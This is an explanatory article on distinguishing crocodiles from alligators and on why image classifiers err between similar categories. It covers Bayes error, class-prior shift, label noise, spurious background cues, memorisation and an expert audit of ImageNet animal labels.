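# Telling Crocodiles from Alligators: Why Machine Vision Errs on Similar Categories, and What Training Data Has to Do with It

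## How crocodiles and alligators differ, and how a machine learns to name them

Crocodiles and alligators are large, semi-aquatic, predatory reptiles of the order Crocodylia, which also contains the caimans and the gharials. People often confuse them, and so do image classifiers, which are computer programs that name the contents of photographs. Telling them apart is a problem of fine-grained recognition, in which the categories look alike overall and differ in small details, as bird species or car models do. Many of the mistakes that image classifiers still make are between categories of this kind. Whether a classifier misnames the animal in a given photograph depends on which parts of the animal are visible, how the program turns a picture into a name, and which examples it learned from.

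### The animals and where they live

The Crocodile Specialist Group, an expert network within the International Union for Conservation of Nature, recognises 26 living species of crocodilian. *Living Crocodylians of the World* (Vliet, Shirley and colleagues, 2024) lists them with their ranges. Sixteen are called crocodiles, six are caimans and two are alligators. The other two are the gharial and the tomistoma, both from Asia. Two more candidate species, a crocodile from southern New Guinea and a dwarf crocodile from West Africa, await formal recognition.

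The American alligator lives in ten states of the southeastern United States, and the Chinese alligator survives in a few patches of habitat along the lower Yangtze. Crocodiles occupy much of Africa, South and Southeast Asia, northern Australia and the warmer parts of the Americas. Over most of the world, a person who knows where a photograph was taken can tell a wild crocodile from a wild alligator by location alone. The exception is southern Florida, the only place where both live in the wild, according to the United States Geological Survey's public answer page *Do alligators and crocodiles exist together anywhere in the world?*

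Even there, alligators are far more common. The Florida Fish and Wildlife Conservation Commission's *Tips to safely co-exist with alligators* (2024) puts the state's alligators at 1.3 million, of every size and in all 67 counties. For the American crocodile, the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *American crocodile (Crocodylus acutus) 5-Year Review* (2022) gives estimates of 698 to 3,150 animals for 2018 to 2021, excluding hatchlings. The counts cover different ages, and the crocodile figure is extrapolated from nests, but even at the highest crocodile estimate, alligators outnumber crocodiles by hundreds to one. The odds are quite different in a mangrove creek on Florida Bay, because most of the crocodiles live along the southern coast, in brackish or salt water. Habitat is still only a hint, because crocodiles also travel inland through Florida's canals, and alligators use brackish marshes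 as well as fresh ones.

The American alligator has recovered, but the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (2008) keeps it listed as "threatened due to similarity of appearance" because it resembles several crocodiles and caimans that are still at risk. The listing lets the agency regulate trade in alligator skins and products.

### What an expert looks at

Most older identification keys relied on skulls, hides and preserved juveniles, so Brazaitis built the key in *The Identification of Living Crocodilians* from features that a zookeeper can check on a live animal. The first of its 27 pairs of contrasting statements concerns the enlarged fourth tooth of the lower jaw. In alligators and caimans, this tooth fits into a socket inside the upper jaw and is hidden when the mouth closes. In crocodiles, it rests in a notch on the outside of the upper jaw and stays visible. The other well-known difference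 is the snout. According to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *American Crocodile* page, a crocodile's snout tapers forward from the eyes, while an alligator's keeps its width and ends in a curve.

The table lists the main differences between the two American species. The measurements and scale patterns come from Brazaitis, and the colours of the young come from the Florida Fish and Wildlife Conservation Commission's *American crocodile* page.

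| Feature | American alligator | American crocodile | Where a photograph loses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snout length, as a multiple of its width at the base | 1 to 1.5 | 1.8 to 2.5 | Very young animals; head-on views; great distance |
| Fourth lower tooth, mouth closed | Out of sight | In view | Jaw under water or open; view from above; distance |
| Large scales on the neck | Three or four rows of two | Usually four in a square with one on each side, but highly variable | Neck under water; low side views; distance |
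| Belly scales | No follicle glands | Follicle glands | Almost any photograph of a wild animal |
| Adult colour | Black with pale crossbands | Grey-green, olive or grey-brown with dark crossbands | Old, dark animals; poor light |
| Colour of the young | Dark with yellow stripes | Light with dark stripes | Distance; poor light |

In a sharp side view of an adult head with its mouth shut, two independent features agree, and the snout proportions of the two species do not overlap. Other photographs are harder to identify. Crocodilians often bask with their mouths open, which rules out the tooth test. Colour is a weak guide in adults because most crocodilians darken with age until the back loses its pattern. Brazaitis advised wetting the animal or rubbing it lightly with mineral oil to bring out the markings, but a photographer cannot do this.

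The tooth and snout are less useful for identifying young animals. Hatchlings of both species are between 22 and 30 centimetres long, so the tooth is tiny. *Knoetschkesuchus langenbergensis gen. nov. sp. nov., a new atoposaurid crocodyliform*, a description of a Jurassic relative, compares its growth with that of living crocodilians, which start out with very short snouts that lengthen later. Adult proportions are therefore of little use for identifying a hatchling, and the stripes are a better guide. However, stripes do not help with every pair of species. Brazaitis reported "extreme difficulty" in separating young American crocodiles from young Morelet's crocodiles, a Central American species.

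An animal that floats with only its eyes and nostrils above the surface hides nearly every feature in the table. Field biologists have the same problem. For *Detectability and impact of repetitive surveys on threatened West African crocodylians* (2021), Ahizi, Kouman and colleagues searched for two species at 38 sites in Côte d'Ivoire at night. They found animals by the shine of a lamp in their eyes and approached as closely as they could. If a crocodile dived before they could identify it, they recorded it as "eyes only".

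From above, the outline of the snout is visible but the side of the jaw is not. For *Eyes in the sky*, Thapa, Thapa and colleagues (2025) flew a drone at 150 metres over 73 kilometres of river in and around Nepal's Chitwan National Park. Three trained analysts separated gharials from muggers, a South Asian crocodile, by the length and shape of the snout, and the team dropped photographs on which identifications conflicted. The team could not tell the animals' age or sex at that height. Each 42.4-megapixel photograph covered about 115 by 130 metres, or roughly two centimetres per pixel, which is far too coarse to show a tooth. Telling an alligator from a crocodile this way would be harder, because their snouts differ much less than a mugger's does from the gharial's exceptionally long, thin one.

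Southern Florida has two more lookalikes. The spectacled caiman, a South American species, now breeds or turns up in the far south of the state. The Florida Fish and Wildlife Conservation Commission compares it to the native crocodile, while *Native and Nonnative Crocodilians of Florida* (Squires, Farris and colleagues) compares it to the native alligator. The same guide describes the Nile crocodile, an occasional escapee or introduction, as very difficult to distinguish from the American crocodile. The Nile crocodile's snout is slightly broader, and the bony plates on its back form a more symmetrical pattern.

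### From an image to a name

A computer could follow Brazaitis's key if a person looked at the animal and answered the questions in it. A program that receives a photograph starts with only a grid of numbers, three for each pixel, which give the strength of red, green and blue. A common input size is 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. If a three-metre crocodile spans the full width of such an image, each pixel covers about 1.3 centimetres of its body, so the fourth tooth takes up a few pixels at best. The same tooth would take up many more in a close-up of the head.

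An image classifier processes this grid in three steps. In the first, a vision encoder turns the image into a list of numbers called features. The encoder is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations with adjustable numbers called weights. In a convolutional network, the early operations respond to small local patterns, such as an edge at a certain angle, and later ones combine these responses over larger areas. A vision transformer, the other common design, cuts the image into patches and repeatedly mixes information between them. ResNet-50, a convolutional network from 2015 that researchers still use as a reference, produces 2,048 features for each image, none of which has to correspond to a trait a zoologist would name.

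The second step turns features into scores. For each class on its list, the model stores one weight per feature. It multiplies each feature by its weight, adds up the products and adds a constant. The result is the score of that class:

score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ + b

A feature that is large for tapering snouts would help the model identify crocodiles if it had a large positive weight for "crocodile" and a negative one for "alligator". A feature that responds to scaly skin in general raises both scores equally, so it does not help distinguish them.

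In the third step a formula called softmax converts scores into probabilities. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of them all:

probability of class k = e^(score of k) / sum of e^(score) over all classes

Suppose a model has three classes and scores a photograph 2.0 for crocodile, 1.5 for alligator and −1.0 for lizard. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 4.48 and 0.37, which sum to 12.24. Dividing each by that sum gives about 60% for crocodile, 37% for alligator and 3% for lizard, so the program prints "crocodile".

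The percentages depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 10 to all three scores would leave the percentages unchanged, and a lead of half a point always makes one class about 1.65 times as probable as the other. The percentages also sum to 100 whatever the picture shows. The 60% comes from this arithmetic, and only comparing the model's predictions with the known answers for many pictures can show whether it is right 60% of the time when it reports 60%.

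### How training sets the weights

The model starts with random weights and improves them by training on a large set of labelled images. For each image, it computes probabilities as above, and a loss function measures how poorly they match the label. The loss is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labelled class, which is zero if that probability is 100%. For the example photograph, the loss is −ln(0.60), about 0.5, if the label is "crocodile" and −ln(0.37), about 1.0, if it is "alligator".

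The next step is to work out how each weight should change to reduce the loss. The loss rises with each score at a rate equal to that class's probability, with one subtracted for the labelled class. If the label is "alligator", the rates are about +0.60 for crocodile, −0.63 for alligator and +0.03 for lizard. Training moves the scores the opposite way, so it lowers the crocodile score, raises the alligator score and barely changes the lizard score. If one could subtract these rates from the scores directly, the same photograph would come out at 66% alligator and 31% crocodile. In practice, an algorithm called backpropagation carries the correction backwards through the network, and every weight changes slightly. The model then repeats the procedure over the entire training set, usually dozens of times.

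When two classes look alike, nearly all of the correction concerns those two classes, and the label determines its direction. The formula cannot detect a wrong label, so a crocodile labeled "alligator" changes the weights as much as a correctly labeled example does.

Training strengthens whatever features lower the loss on the training examples, whether or not those features are teeth and snouts. If most of the crocodiles in the examples lie among mangrove roots and most of the alligators lie on lawns, the classifier can tell them apart by the roots and the grass. Researchers call such a feature a spurious cue because it predicts the label in the training data but doesn't define the category. What a classifier learns about crocodilians therefore depends on its training distribution, which is the mix of categories, places, poses and picture styles in the examples.

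### ImageNet-1k and the crocodile with no right answer

Many of the classifiers in the research literature are trained on ImageNet-1k, a selection of 1,000 classes from a larger collection called ImageNet. Created for a yearly competition that began in 2010, it became the standard test of image recognition. It has about 1.3 million training images, at most 1,300 for any class, and a separate validation set of 50 images per class on which researchers measure accuracy. In *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick (2022) counted 269 classes of living wild animals, 35 of them reptiles. They wrote that the candidate images came from an image search engine, which relies on the words that photographers attach to their pictures, and that members of the public without zoological training then checked the images against the class names. Experts who later reviewed the animal photographs found many wrong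 labels.

The class names come from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns by meaning. Two of them refer to living crocodilians: "African crocodile", also listed as "Nile crocodile", and "American alligator". The other 24 species have no class. This fits a wider pattern. Luccioni and Rolnick found that of about sixty eagle species, only the bald eagle, the national bird of the United States, has a class.

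A model trained on this list is a closed-set classifier, meaning that it must choose one label from a fixed list. A photograph of an American crocodile on a beach in Florida Bay, however clear, is an out-of-vocabulary image because its true category is not on that list. The softmax still divides 100% among the 1,000 classes, and the model outputs the class with the largest share. "African crocodile" would be the more forgivable answer, because the two species belong to the same genus and are very hard to tell apart, even according to the Florida guide. "American alligator" would name an animal from the right continent but a different family. A test that only counts matches would have to mark both answers wrong or leave the photograph out, and either way the score would not show how well the model had analyzed the animal's head.

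When an ImageNet classifier names an American crocodile an alligator, part of the reason is that its list of 1,000 classes has no better name, and more training on the same classes would not add one. A longer list would help but would not solve the problem entirely. Vliet and colleagues describe an old and stable zone where American and Morelet's crocodiles interbreed, and a hybrid from there has no single right label even on a list of all 26 species. Names also change. Vliet and colleagues now list the West African crocodile as a separate species, but it was long considered a population of the Nile crocodile, so an older photograph could have been labeled "African crocodile" in good faith and still show what zoologists now regard as a different animal.

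### Models that learn from captions

CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021, has no fixed list of classes. Its two encoders, one for images and one for text, produce lists of numbers of the same length. OpenAI trained it on about 400 million images from the internet, each paired with the text that accompanied it. In each training step, the model takes a batch of these pairs and computes how closely every image matches every caption. A batch of 1,000 pairs gives a million similarity scores, of which 1,000 belong to true pairs. A softmax turns each image's scores into probabilities across the captions, as it would across classes, and another does the same for each caption across the images. Training raises the similarity of the true pairs and lowers that of the rest. To classify a photograph, a user writes candidate captions such as "a photo of an American crocodile" and "a photo of an American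 alligator", and the model picks the closest match. Adding a species requires another caption but no retraining. However, the model can choose only among the captions it is given, and it can separate two species only as well as its features allow. During training, a crocodile photograph is compared only with the captions in its batch, few of which are likely to be about alligators.

A vision-language model takes images and text together and answers in text. Most designs start with a vision encoder, often from CLIP or a similar model, which turns the picture into a sequence of feature lists, roughly one for each patch. A smaller component, the connector, converts these into the numerical form that the language model uses for pieces of words. The language model then processes the picture and the question as one sequence and produces its answer piece by piece, with a softmax over its whole vocabulary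 at every step. LLaVA, an open model from 2023, joined CLIP's vision encoder to an existing language model with a single-layer connector. Its developers first trained the connector on captioned images, then trained the connector and the language model together on questions and answers about pictures. The answer to "Is this a crocodile or an alligator?" therefore depends on the features that the encoder extracted, the associations that the language model learned from text, and any clues in the question. If the user adds that the picture comes from Louisiana, "alligator" may become more probable even though the image is the same. Such a model can also reply that the animal is a crocodilian of uncertain species, which an ImageNet classifier cannot do.

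## What theory says about learning to separate similar categories

A classifier can call an alligator a crocodile for several reasons. The photograph may not contain enough information to tell the two apart. Crocodiles may make up a larger share of the training photographs than of the photographs people later submit. Some training labels may be wrong, or the classifier may have learned to rely more on the riverbank than on the teeth. Each kind of error requires a different mathematical analysis and a different remedy, and collecting more photographs reduces only some of them.

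### When the photograph lacks the answer

Suppose someone knew, for every possible image x, the true probability η(x) that it shows a crocodile and not an alligator. No classifier could do better than to name the likelier animal each time, and it would still be wrong with probability η(x) or 1 − η(x), whichever is smaller. The average of these unavoidable errors is the Bayes error:

Bayes error = average over all images of min(η(x), 1 − η(x))

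Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, define the Bayes error as the lowest expected error that any classifier can reach. It is zero if every image could belong to only one of the two classes. It depends only on the images and on how common each class is, so a better model cannot change it.

Suppose that half of a set of side-view photographs show crocodiles and half show alligators. A lower tooth seems to stick out in 95% of the crocodile photographs and in 5% of the alligator photographs, where an injury or a glint of light imitates it. If the tooth is the only clue, the probability η that an image shows a crocodile is 0.95 with a tooth and 0.05 without, and the Bayes error is 5%. If water covers every jaw, the two species are indistinguishable, so η is 0.50 for every image and the Bayes error is 50%. If water covers the jaw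 in only a fifth of the photographs, the Bayes error is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 50% = 14%, and 10 of those percentage points come from the photographs with hidden jaws.

The same thing happens whenever different images become identical, because mixing likely crocodiles with likely alligators brings the probability closer to one half. *On The Classification-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff* (2019) proves that no processing of an image, including blurring, cropping and shrinking, can lower the Bayes error. *On Convergence of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers over Feature Transformations* (2020) gives the example of a function that drops the minus sign from a number, which makes two classes identical if one has the negative numbers and the other has their positive counterparts. *Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality* (2021) proves that a reversible change does not raise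 the Bayes error, and many irreversible changes don't either. Cropping out a strip of sky probably removes no information about the species, and hiding the tooth removes little if the snout is in plain view.

If a vision encoder produces the same features for a crocodile and an alligator, no later processing can separate them by appearance, however capable the language model attached to the encoder is.

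The theorem concerns an ideal classifier, which already knows every η(x). A real classifier has to learn from limited examples, and processing the input can make that easier. *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* (2025) proves, for a simple classifier, that compressing the input to fewer dimensions can lower the error after training even though it cannot lower the Bayes error. Cropping a photograph to the animal's head could therefore help a real model.

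Nobody knows η(x) for real photographs, so the Bayes error is hard to measure. Ishida and colleagues proposed asking many people to label each image and treating the share who choose a class as the probability of that class. They applied this to CIFAR-10H, which has 47 to 63 human labels for each of 10,000 tiny images of animals and vehicles. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, point out that the estimate is higher than the measured error of a vision transformer, so it cannot be the true limit. They prove that having too few labellers biases the estimate downwards, so a shortage of labellers does not explain the gap. They attribute the gap to how people labelled the images. The original collectors found pictures by searching for class names and then shrank them to 32 by 32 pixels, while the later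 labellers saw only the shrunken versions.

Even well-calibrated probabilities can give a wrong estimate of the Bayes error. If half the photographs in a set show crocodiles and half show alligators, a model that outputs 50% for every photograph is perfectly calibrated. Averaging its probabilities would put the Bayes error at 50%, even if every photograph were a sharp close-up of a head. A classifier's confidence is therefore not enough to show that it has reached the Bayes error on crocodilians.

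### When one species is much more common than the other

The examples above assumed equal numbers of both animals. In prior shift, the mix of classes changes between training and use, while the photographs of each class keep the same range of appearances. The correction follows from Bayes' rule:

P(crocodile | image) = P(image | crocodile) × P(crocodile) / P(image)

The same equation holds for alligators. Dividing one by the other cancels P(image) and leaves a product of two ratios:

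P(crocodile | image) / P(alligator | image) = [P(image | crocodile) / P(image | alligator)] × [P(crocodile) / P(alligator)]

The first ratio on the right is the strength of the visible evidence, and the second is how common crocodiles are relative to alligators. Suppose the evidence favours crocodile by 3 to 1. If a model is trained on equal numbers of each, the second ratio is 1, so the odds are 3 to 1 and the model outputs 75%. Where people photograph alligators 99 times as often, the odds are 3 × 1/99, or 3 to 99, so the correct probability of a crocodile is 3/102, about 3%.

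Counting photographs shows why the drop is so large. Suppose 100 of 10,000 photographs show crocodiles and 9,900 show alligators, and the snout looks tapered in 60% of the crocodile photographs and 20% of the alligator ones. Then 60 crocodiles and 1,980 alligators have tapered-looking snouts, so crocodiles are again about 3% of the total (60 out of 2,040). Labeling all 2,040 as alligators produces 60 mistakes, while labeling them all as crocodiles produces 1,980. However, those 60 mistakes are all missed crocodiles, which is a problem for someone trying to count crocodiles.

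With more than two classes, the correction multiplies each probability by the class's new share divided by its old share, then rescales the results to sum to 100%. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) sets out the derivation, although one line wrongly holds P(class | image) fixed instead of P(image | class). In the example, the model's 75% and 25% become 0.75 × 0.01/0.50 = 0.015 and 0.25 × 0.99/0.50 = 0.495, so the 75% falls to 0.015/(0.015 + 0.495), or about 3%. In a softmax classifier, this amounts to adding log(new share/old share) to each class's score, so the model needs no retraining.

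The correction can also favour crocodiles. In a mangrove creek with four photographs of crocodiles for every one of an alligator, the same evidence gives odds of 12 to 1 for crocodile, or a probability of 92%. Strong evidence can overcome a lopsided mix. If a clear side view favoured crocodile by 1,000 to 1, the probability of a crocodile would still be 91% where alligators are 99 times as common.

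The model may still have learned well. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) shows, with simulated data, that even the best possible classifier for the original mix of classes is miscalibrated after that mix changes. More training photographs in the same proportions would not help, because 75% is the right answer for those proportions. ImageNet-1k caps class size, so its mix does not reflect how often people meet each animal.

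Applying the formula requires knowing each species' share of the new photographs. A wildlife census doesn't provide this, because it counts animals, and tourists may photograph a rare crocodile far more often than a common alligator. The model's original probabilities also have to be accurate, and Ushio and colleagues note that those of modern neural networks often are not. The most doubtful assumption is that each species looks the same in both settings. *Shift Happens* (2021) distinguishes prior shift from changes that also affect what the members of a class look like. If a model learned from sunny zoo photographs and its users send in pictures of floating animals at dusk, the 3 to 1 ratio is itself wrong, and reweighting will not correct it.

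### When training labels are wrong

Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018), in *Classification with imperfect training labels*, start from an equation that links the true probability of a class to the probability of its label. With crocodiles and alligators, it reads:

P(label "crocodile" | image) = η × (1 − share of crocodiles mislabelled) + (1 − η) × (share of alligators mislabelled)

With unlimited data, a flexible model trained on the labels will output the probability that a photograph is labeled "crocodile". If 20% of the photographs of each species are mislabeled as the other, that probability is 0.2 + 0.6η, where η is the true probability that the photograph shows a crocodile. The model's confidence therefore falls from 90% to 74% for a photograph with η = 0.9, but the decision boundary stays in place because η = 0.5 still gives 50%. The same holds for any error rate below one half, as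 long as it is equal for both species.

If labellers call 40% of alligators "crocodile" and mislabel no crocodiles, the right-hand side is η + 0.4(1 − η), or 0.4 + 0.6η. This exceeds 0.5 whenever η exceeds 1/6, so the model predicts "crocodile" for some animals that are probably alligators.

| True probability of crocodile | Model output if 20% of each species is mislabelled | Model output if 40% of alligators and no crocodiles are mislabelled |
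|---|---|---|
| 2% | 21%, alligator | 41%, alligator |
| 10% | 26%, alligator | 46%, alligator |
| 20% | 32%, alligator | 52%, crocodile |
| 50% | 50%, tie | 70%, crocodile |
| 90% | 74%, crocodile | 94%, crocodile |

Even the one-sided errors change a photograph's label only when its true probability of showing a crocodile is between one sixth and one half, so a clear alligator, with a probability of 2%, is still labeled an alligator. Photographs in that range might be rare in a collection of sharp head portraits and common in a collection of distant, half-submerged animals.

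The one-sided errors also do not change how the photographs are ranked, since a higher true probability still gives a higher output. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), which applies this idea to telescope data, concludes that the only difficulty is finding the right threshold. In the example, the threshold for "crocodile" would be 70%. Finding it requires knowing how often the labellers were wrong, which takes an audit by experts.

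With many classes, how the wrong labels are distributed matters as much as how many there are. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) gives the general condition that wrong labels must not change which class is most likely for any image. Suppose that 60% of the alligators in ImageNet-1k had wrong labels, spread evenly over the other 999 classes. Each wrong class would receive about 0.06% of the alligators, and "American alligator" would still be by far the most common label for a clear image of an alligator. If all the wrong labels were "African crocodile", 60% of the alligators would be labeled as crocodiles and only 40% as alligators. People are much more likely to confuse an alligator with a crocodile than with a teapot, so this problem is more likely to affect similar categories.

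Labelling mistakes that depend on the particular animal are worse still. If labellers call every old, dark crocodile an alligator, the training set is identical to the one they would produce if those animals really were alligators, so no amount of such data can correct the error. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (2023) states more generally that when mislabelling depends on both the image and the class, no learning method can guarantee a worst-case error below a level proportional to the amount of noise.

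The reassuring result about equal error rates does not hold for every method. Cannings and colleagues simulated two overlapping groups of points, with nine tenths of the points in one group, and flipped 30% of the labels at random. Among the points labelled as the rarer class, 27 labels were then wrong for every 7 that were right. Two flexible methods, nearest neighbours and support vector machines, still performed well as the training set grew. Linear discriminant analysis, an older method that fits a bell-shaped distribution to each class, had an error rate that stayed above the Bayes error of 7% however much data it had. Cannings and colleagues prove that equal noise generally keeps this method from reaching the Bayes error unless the classes are equally common.

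A neural network is flexible enough to memorize individual wrong labels. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) cites an experiment in which a network fitted over 90% of the ImageNet training images after researchers had replaced all the labels with random ones. The arithmetic in the table describes a model that averages over many similar photographs, so it may not apply to a network that fits every training image separately.

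### Why training favours an easy cue

Even with correct labels, a classifier may rely on the riverbank, partly because the riverbank helps predict the species in the training set. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) formalizes this with a small model. Suppose each photograph yields two noisy measurements, one of the anatomy and one of the background. The anatomy measurement averages +1 for crocodiles and −1 for alligators. The background measurement averages +2 for mangroves and −2 for lawns. Both vary around their averages with a standard deviation of 1.

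If every crocodile in the training set lies among mangroves and every alligator lies on a lawn, the best linear rule weights each measurement by its average, so it counts the background twice as heavily as the anatomy. This rule is right on 98.7% of photographs that follow the pattern but only 9% of those that break it, such as a crocodile on a lawn. A rule that used the anatomy alone would be right on 84% of either kind. In a test where nine tenths of the photographs follow the pattern, the rule that relies on the background still beats the anatomical rule, with about 90% overall, so an average score can hide its failures on the remaining tenth.

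The other reason lies in how training proceeds, and it applies even when the anatomy identifies every animal perfectly. The linear model in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) has two features without noise. The anatomical one has strength β_c and always matches the label. The spurious one has strength β_s and matches the label in a share α of the examples. If both weights start at zero, the first update to each is proportional to the average product of its feature and the label. This is β_c for the anatomy and β_s(2α − 1) for the background, so the background takes the lead when

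β_s(2α − 1) > β_c

Suppose the background is four times as strong as the anatomy, because it fills most of the frame while the tooth covers a few pixels, and suppose it matches the label in 90% of photographs. Subtracting the 10% where it doesn't match gives 0.8, so the weight on the background starts to grow 4 × 0.8 = 3.2 times as fast as the weight on the anatomy.

Once the model has learned to use the background, training pushes it less towards using the anatomy. Under cross-entropy loss, the correction from each photograph is proportional to the probability that the model gives to the wrong class, which starts at 0.5 for every photograph. Suppose the background matches the class in 90% of photographs, and the model uses only the background, with 90% confidence. It then gives the wrong class a probability of 0.1 on the matching photographs and 0.9 on the others, so the average push towards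 using the anatomy is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. If both percentages were 99%, the average would be about 0.02, one twenty-fifth of its initial value. In this linear model, the anatomy eventually outweighs the background because it alone fits every photograph, but training may stop long before that.

An easy cue can also hinder a neural network from learning a difficult one. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) studied inputs made of many entries, each +1 or −1. The correct label depends on whether the first two entries differ, so neither is informative alone. A third entry, the easy cue, matches the label in nearly every example. Snout length and width are a milder case of the first two entries, since both grow with the animal and only their ratio separates the species.

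They proved that a two-layer network learns the third entry, the spurious cue, first and exponentially fast. Once the network classifies most examples correctly by this cue, learning slows, and the true rule remains suppressed. As the inputs get longer, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the cue matches and 0% on those where it does not. This happens even with roughly as much data as the network would need to learn the true rule if the cue were absent. The full proof requires the share of mismatched examples to shrink towards zero as the inputs get longer. For a constant share, they report preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the true rule but also keeps the spurious cue.

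Researchers call this preference for easy features simplicity bias. In the experiments in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), every feature predicted the label perfectly, but the networks used only the simplest one. Scrambling that feature reduced their performance to chance, while scrambling the complex ones had no effect. Training did not push the networks to use the complex features, because all the features indicated the same label in every training example.

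What counts as simple in a photograph is less clear. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that the field lacks a general, rigorous definition of a feature, which is why earlier demonstrations used partly artificial images. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) lists several competing measures of difficulty, including the size of the network needed to learn a feature and the feature's size and position in the image. Judged by size and position, a fourth tooth is difficult and a lawn is easy, but no theorem establishes this for a modern network trained on wildlife photographs. Model capacity also matters. In the artificial tasks of *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (2023), models of a fixed size relied more on spurious cues as the true task became harder, and larger models relied on them less.

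These results suggest that adding photographs of crocodiles on lawns and alligators among mangroves would help by weakening the spurious cue. Adding a thousand more photographs of crocodiles among mangroves would strengthen it. Experiments with altered backgrounds test whether real classifiers behave this way.

### Rare kinds and the need to memorise

Some crocodiles are hard to classify because the training set contains very few others like them. Feldman's theory treats each class as a mixture of many subpopulations. For crocodiles, these might include adults basking on a bank, hatchlings in a researcher's hand and animals photographed from a drone. A few are common and many are rare, which gives the data a long tail. The learning method starts without information about how common each subpopulation is.

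Feldman defines memorisation by comparing two training runs:

memorisation of an example = P(correct label after training with the example) − P(correct label after training without it)

If a model names a certain hatchling correctly 95% of the time when its photograph is in the training set, and 20% of the time when it is not, the difference is 0.75. Feldman suggests that a label might count as memorised when this difference is above a threshold such as 0.5. The definition covers only the label, so a model can meet it without storing the picture.

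Memorising a single odd example may be useless, because nothing like it may ever recur, but a training set does not show which of its odd examples are one-offs. Suppose that half of all photographs come from 500 rare subpopulations, each supplying one photograph in a thousand, and the other half come from 500,000 extremely rare ones, each supplying one in a million. In a training set of 1,000 photographs, about 184 of the rare subpopulations and about 500 of the extremely rare ones will appear exactly once.

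The learning method cannot distinguish which of those 684 single examples come from extremely rare subpopulations. Memorising the 500 that do barely improves accuracy, since their subpopulations supply only 0.05% of future photographs. The other 184 subpopulations supply 18.4%, and a method that does not memorise single examples loses accuracy on all of them. The best policy is therefore to memorise all 684.

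Feldman's theorem turns this argument into an inequality:

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × expected number of single examples that the model gets wrong

Here τ₁ is the average share of future data that comes from a subpopulation, given that it appeared exactly once in training. In the example it is about 0.027%, or 0.27/n, where n is the number of training examples. Feldman also works out a case with 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 training examples, in which the second most common subpopulation is half as common as the first, the third is a third as common, and so on. About 17% of the training examples are then the only ones from their subpopulation, and each of these that the model fails to fit lowers accuracy by 0.47/n. With ten equally common classes, a method that does not memorise them has an error about 7 percentage points above the optimum of about 15%.

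The argument extends to labels that may be wrong. If the only photograph of a certain kind of hatchling is labelled "alligator", fitting that label is still best as long as it is more likely to be right than any other, given the rest of the data. The less reliable the label is, the less harm there is in ignoring it. If one adult crocodile is mislabelled among hundreds of correctly labelled ones, however, the model can infer the right label from the others, so memorising the wrong one is unnecessary and may do harm.

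The theorem depends on the shape of the tail. If no subpopulation has a frequency near one in n, ignoring single examples adds negligible error, even if there are many of them. The theorem also assumes that every member of a subpopulation has the same label and that subpopulations do not overlap, which excludes the ambiguous photographs that cause Bayes error. Feldman expects the main argument to hold under some overlap, but does not work out the general case.

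Applying the theorem to images also requires assuming that fitting one photograph improves predictions for others of its kind. Feldman proves this for some linear classifiers under certain conditions, and argues that deep networks probably behave similarly. The theorem also requires some labels that the model cannot predict from the rest of the data. An encoder already trained on millions of animal pictures may group hatchlings by their stripes, so that learning to label another hatchling takes less memorisation, but the theorem doesn't estimate how much less. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey of this research, cautions that it is unclear how far such theoretical settings apply to typical datasets.

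Memorised examples may also help beyond their own subpopulation. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the theory to combinations of rare features, with a proof for a linear setting. By analogy, a model that had memorised one crocodile in fog and one hatchling in clear weather might be better at recognising a hatchling in fog.

*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports results consistent with Feldman's account. The paper compares vision transformers trained with and without a penalty that suppresses memorisation, on a version of ImageNet with many scarce classes. With the penalty, the model failed to learn classes that had fewer than 80 training images. For larger classes, the penalty only sometimes improved accuracy. The penalty may also have impaired other kinds of learning. The test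 varied only the size of whole classes, while Feldman's theorem also covers rare subpopulations within a common class, such as the few hatchlings among a thousand adult crocodiles.

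## What experts found when they checked the labels

The error rates in the examples above, such as 40% of alligators labelled "crocodile", were made up for the arithmetic. Measuring real ones requires experts to recheck the photographs. Luccioni and Rolnick recruited 20 experts to check every wild animal in the validation set of ImageNet-1k. The label was wrong for 12.3% of the photographs, and for 27% of those in the reptile classes.

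### An audit of 13,450 photographs

Each annotator had at least a graduate-level education in the group of animals they checked. Together they went through 269 classes of 50 images each. For each class, they recorded whether its name clearly defined a species or group of species, and whether it overlapped with another class. For each image, they recorded whether the label fitted the animal ("yes", "no" or "maybe") and noted blur, people, other species in the frame, and fakes such as stuffed toys.

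Three specialists independently checked the labels for reptiles and amphibians, and the majority decided. Ties counted in favour of the original label, so the reported error rates are more likely to be too low than too high. Agreement across all groups averaged 0.72 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is full agreement.

Birds had the lowest rate of label errors, 7%, and reptiles had the highest. In sixteen classes, at least half of the images showed the wrong animal, and for the black-footed ferret, an endangered North American species, 98% did. Classes that name a single species had a higher error rate (15.5%) than broader ones such as "scorpion" (9.2%), as one would expect if look-alikes cause many of the errors. Poor photographs explain little of the reptiles' high error rate, since the annotators judged only 0.9% of reptile images too blurry or low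 in quality to identify.

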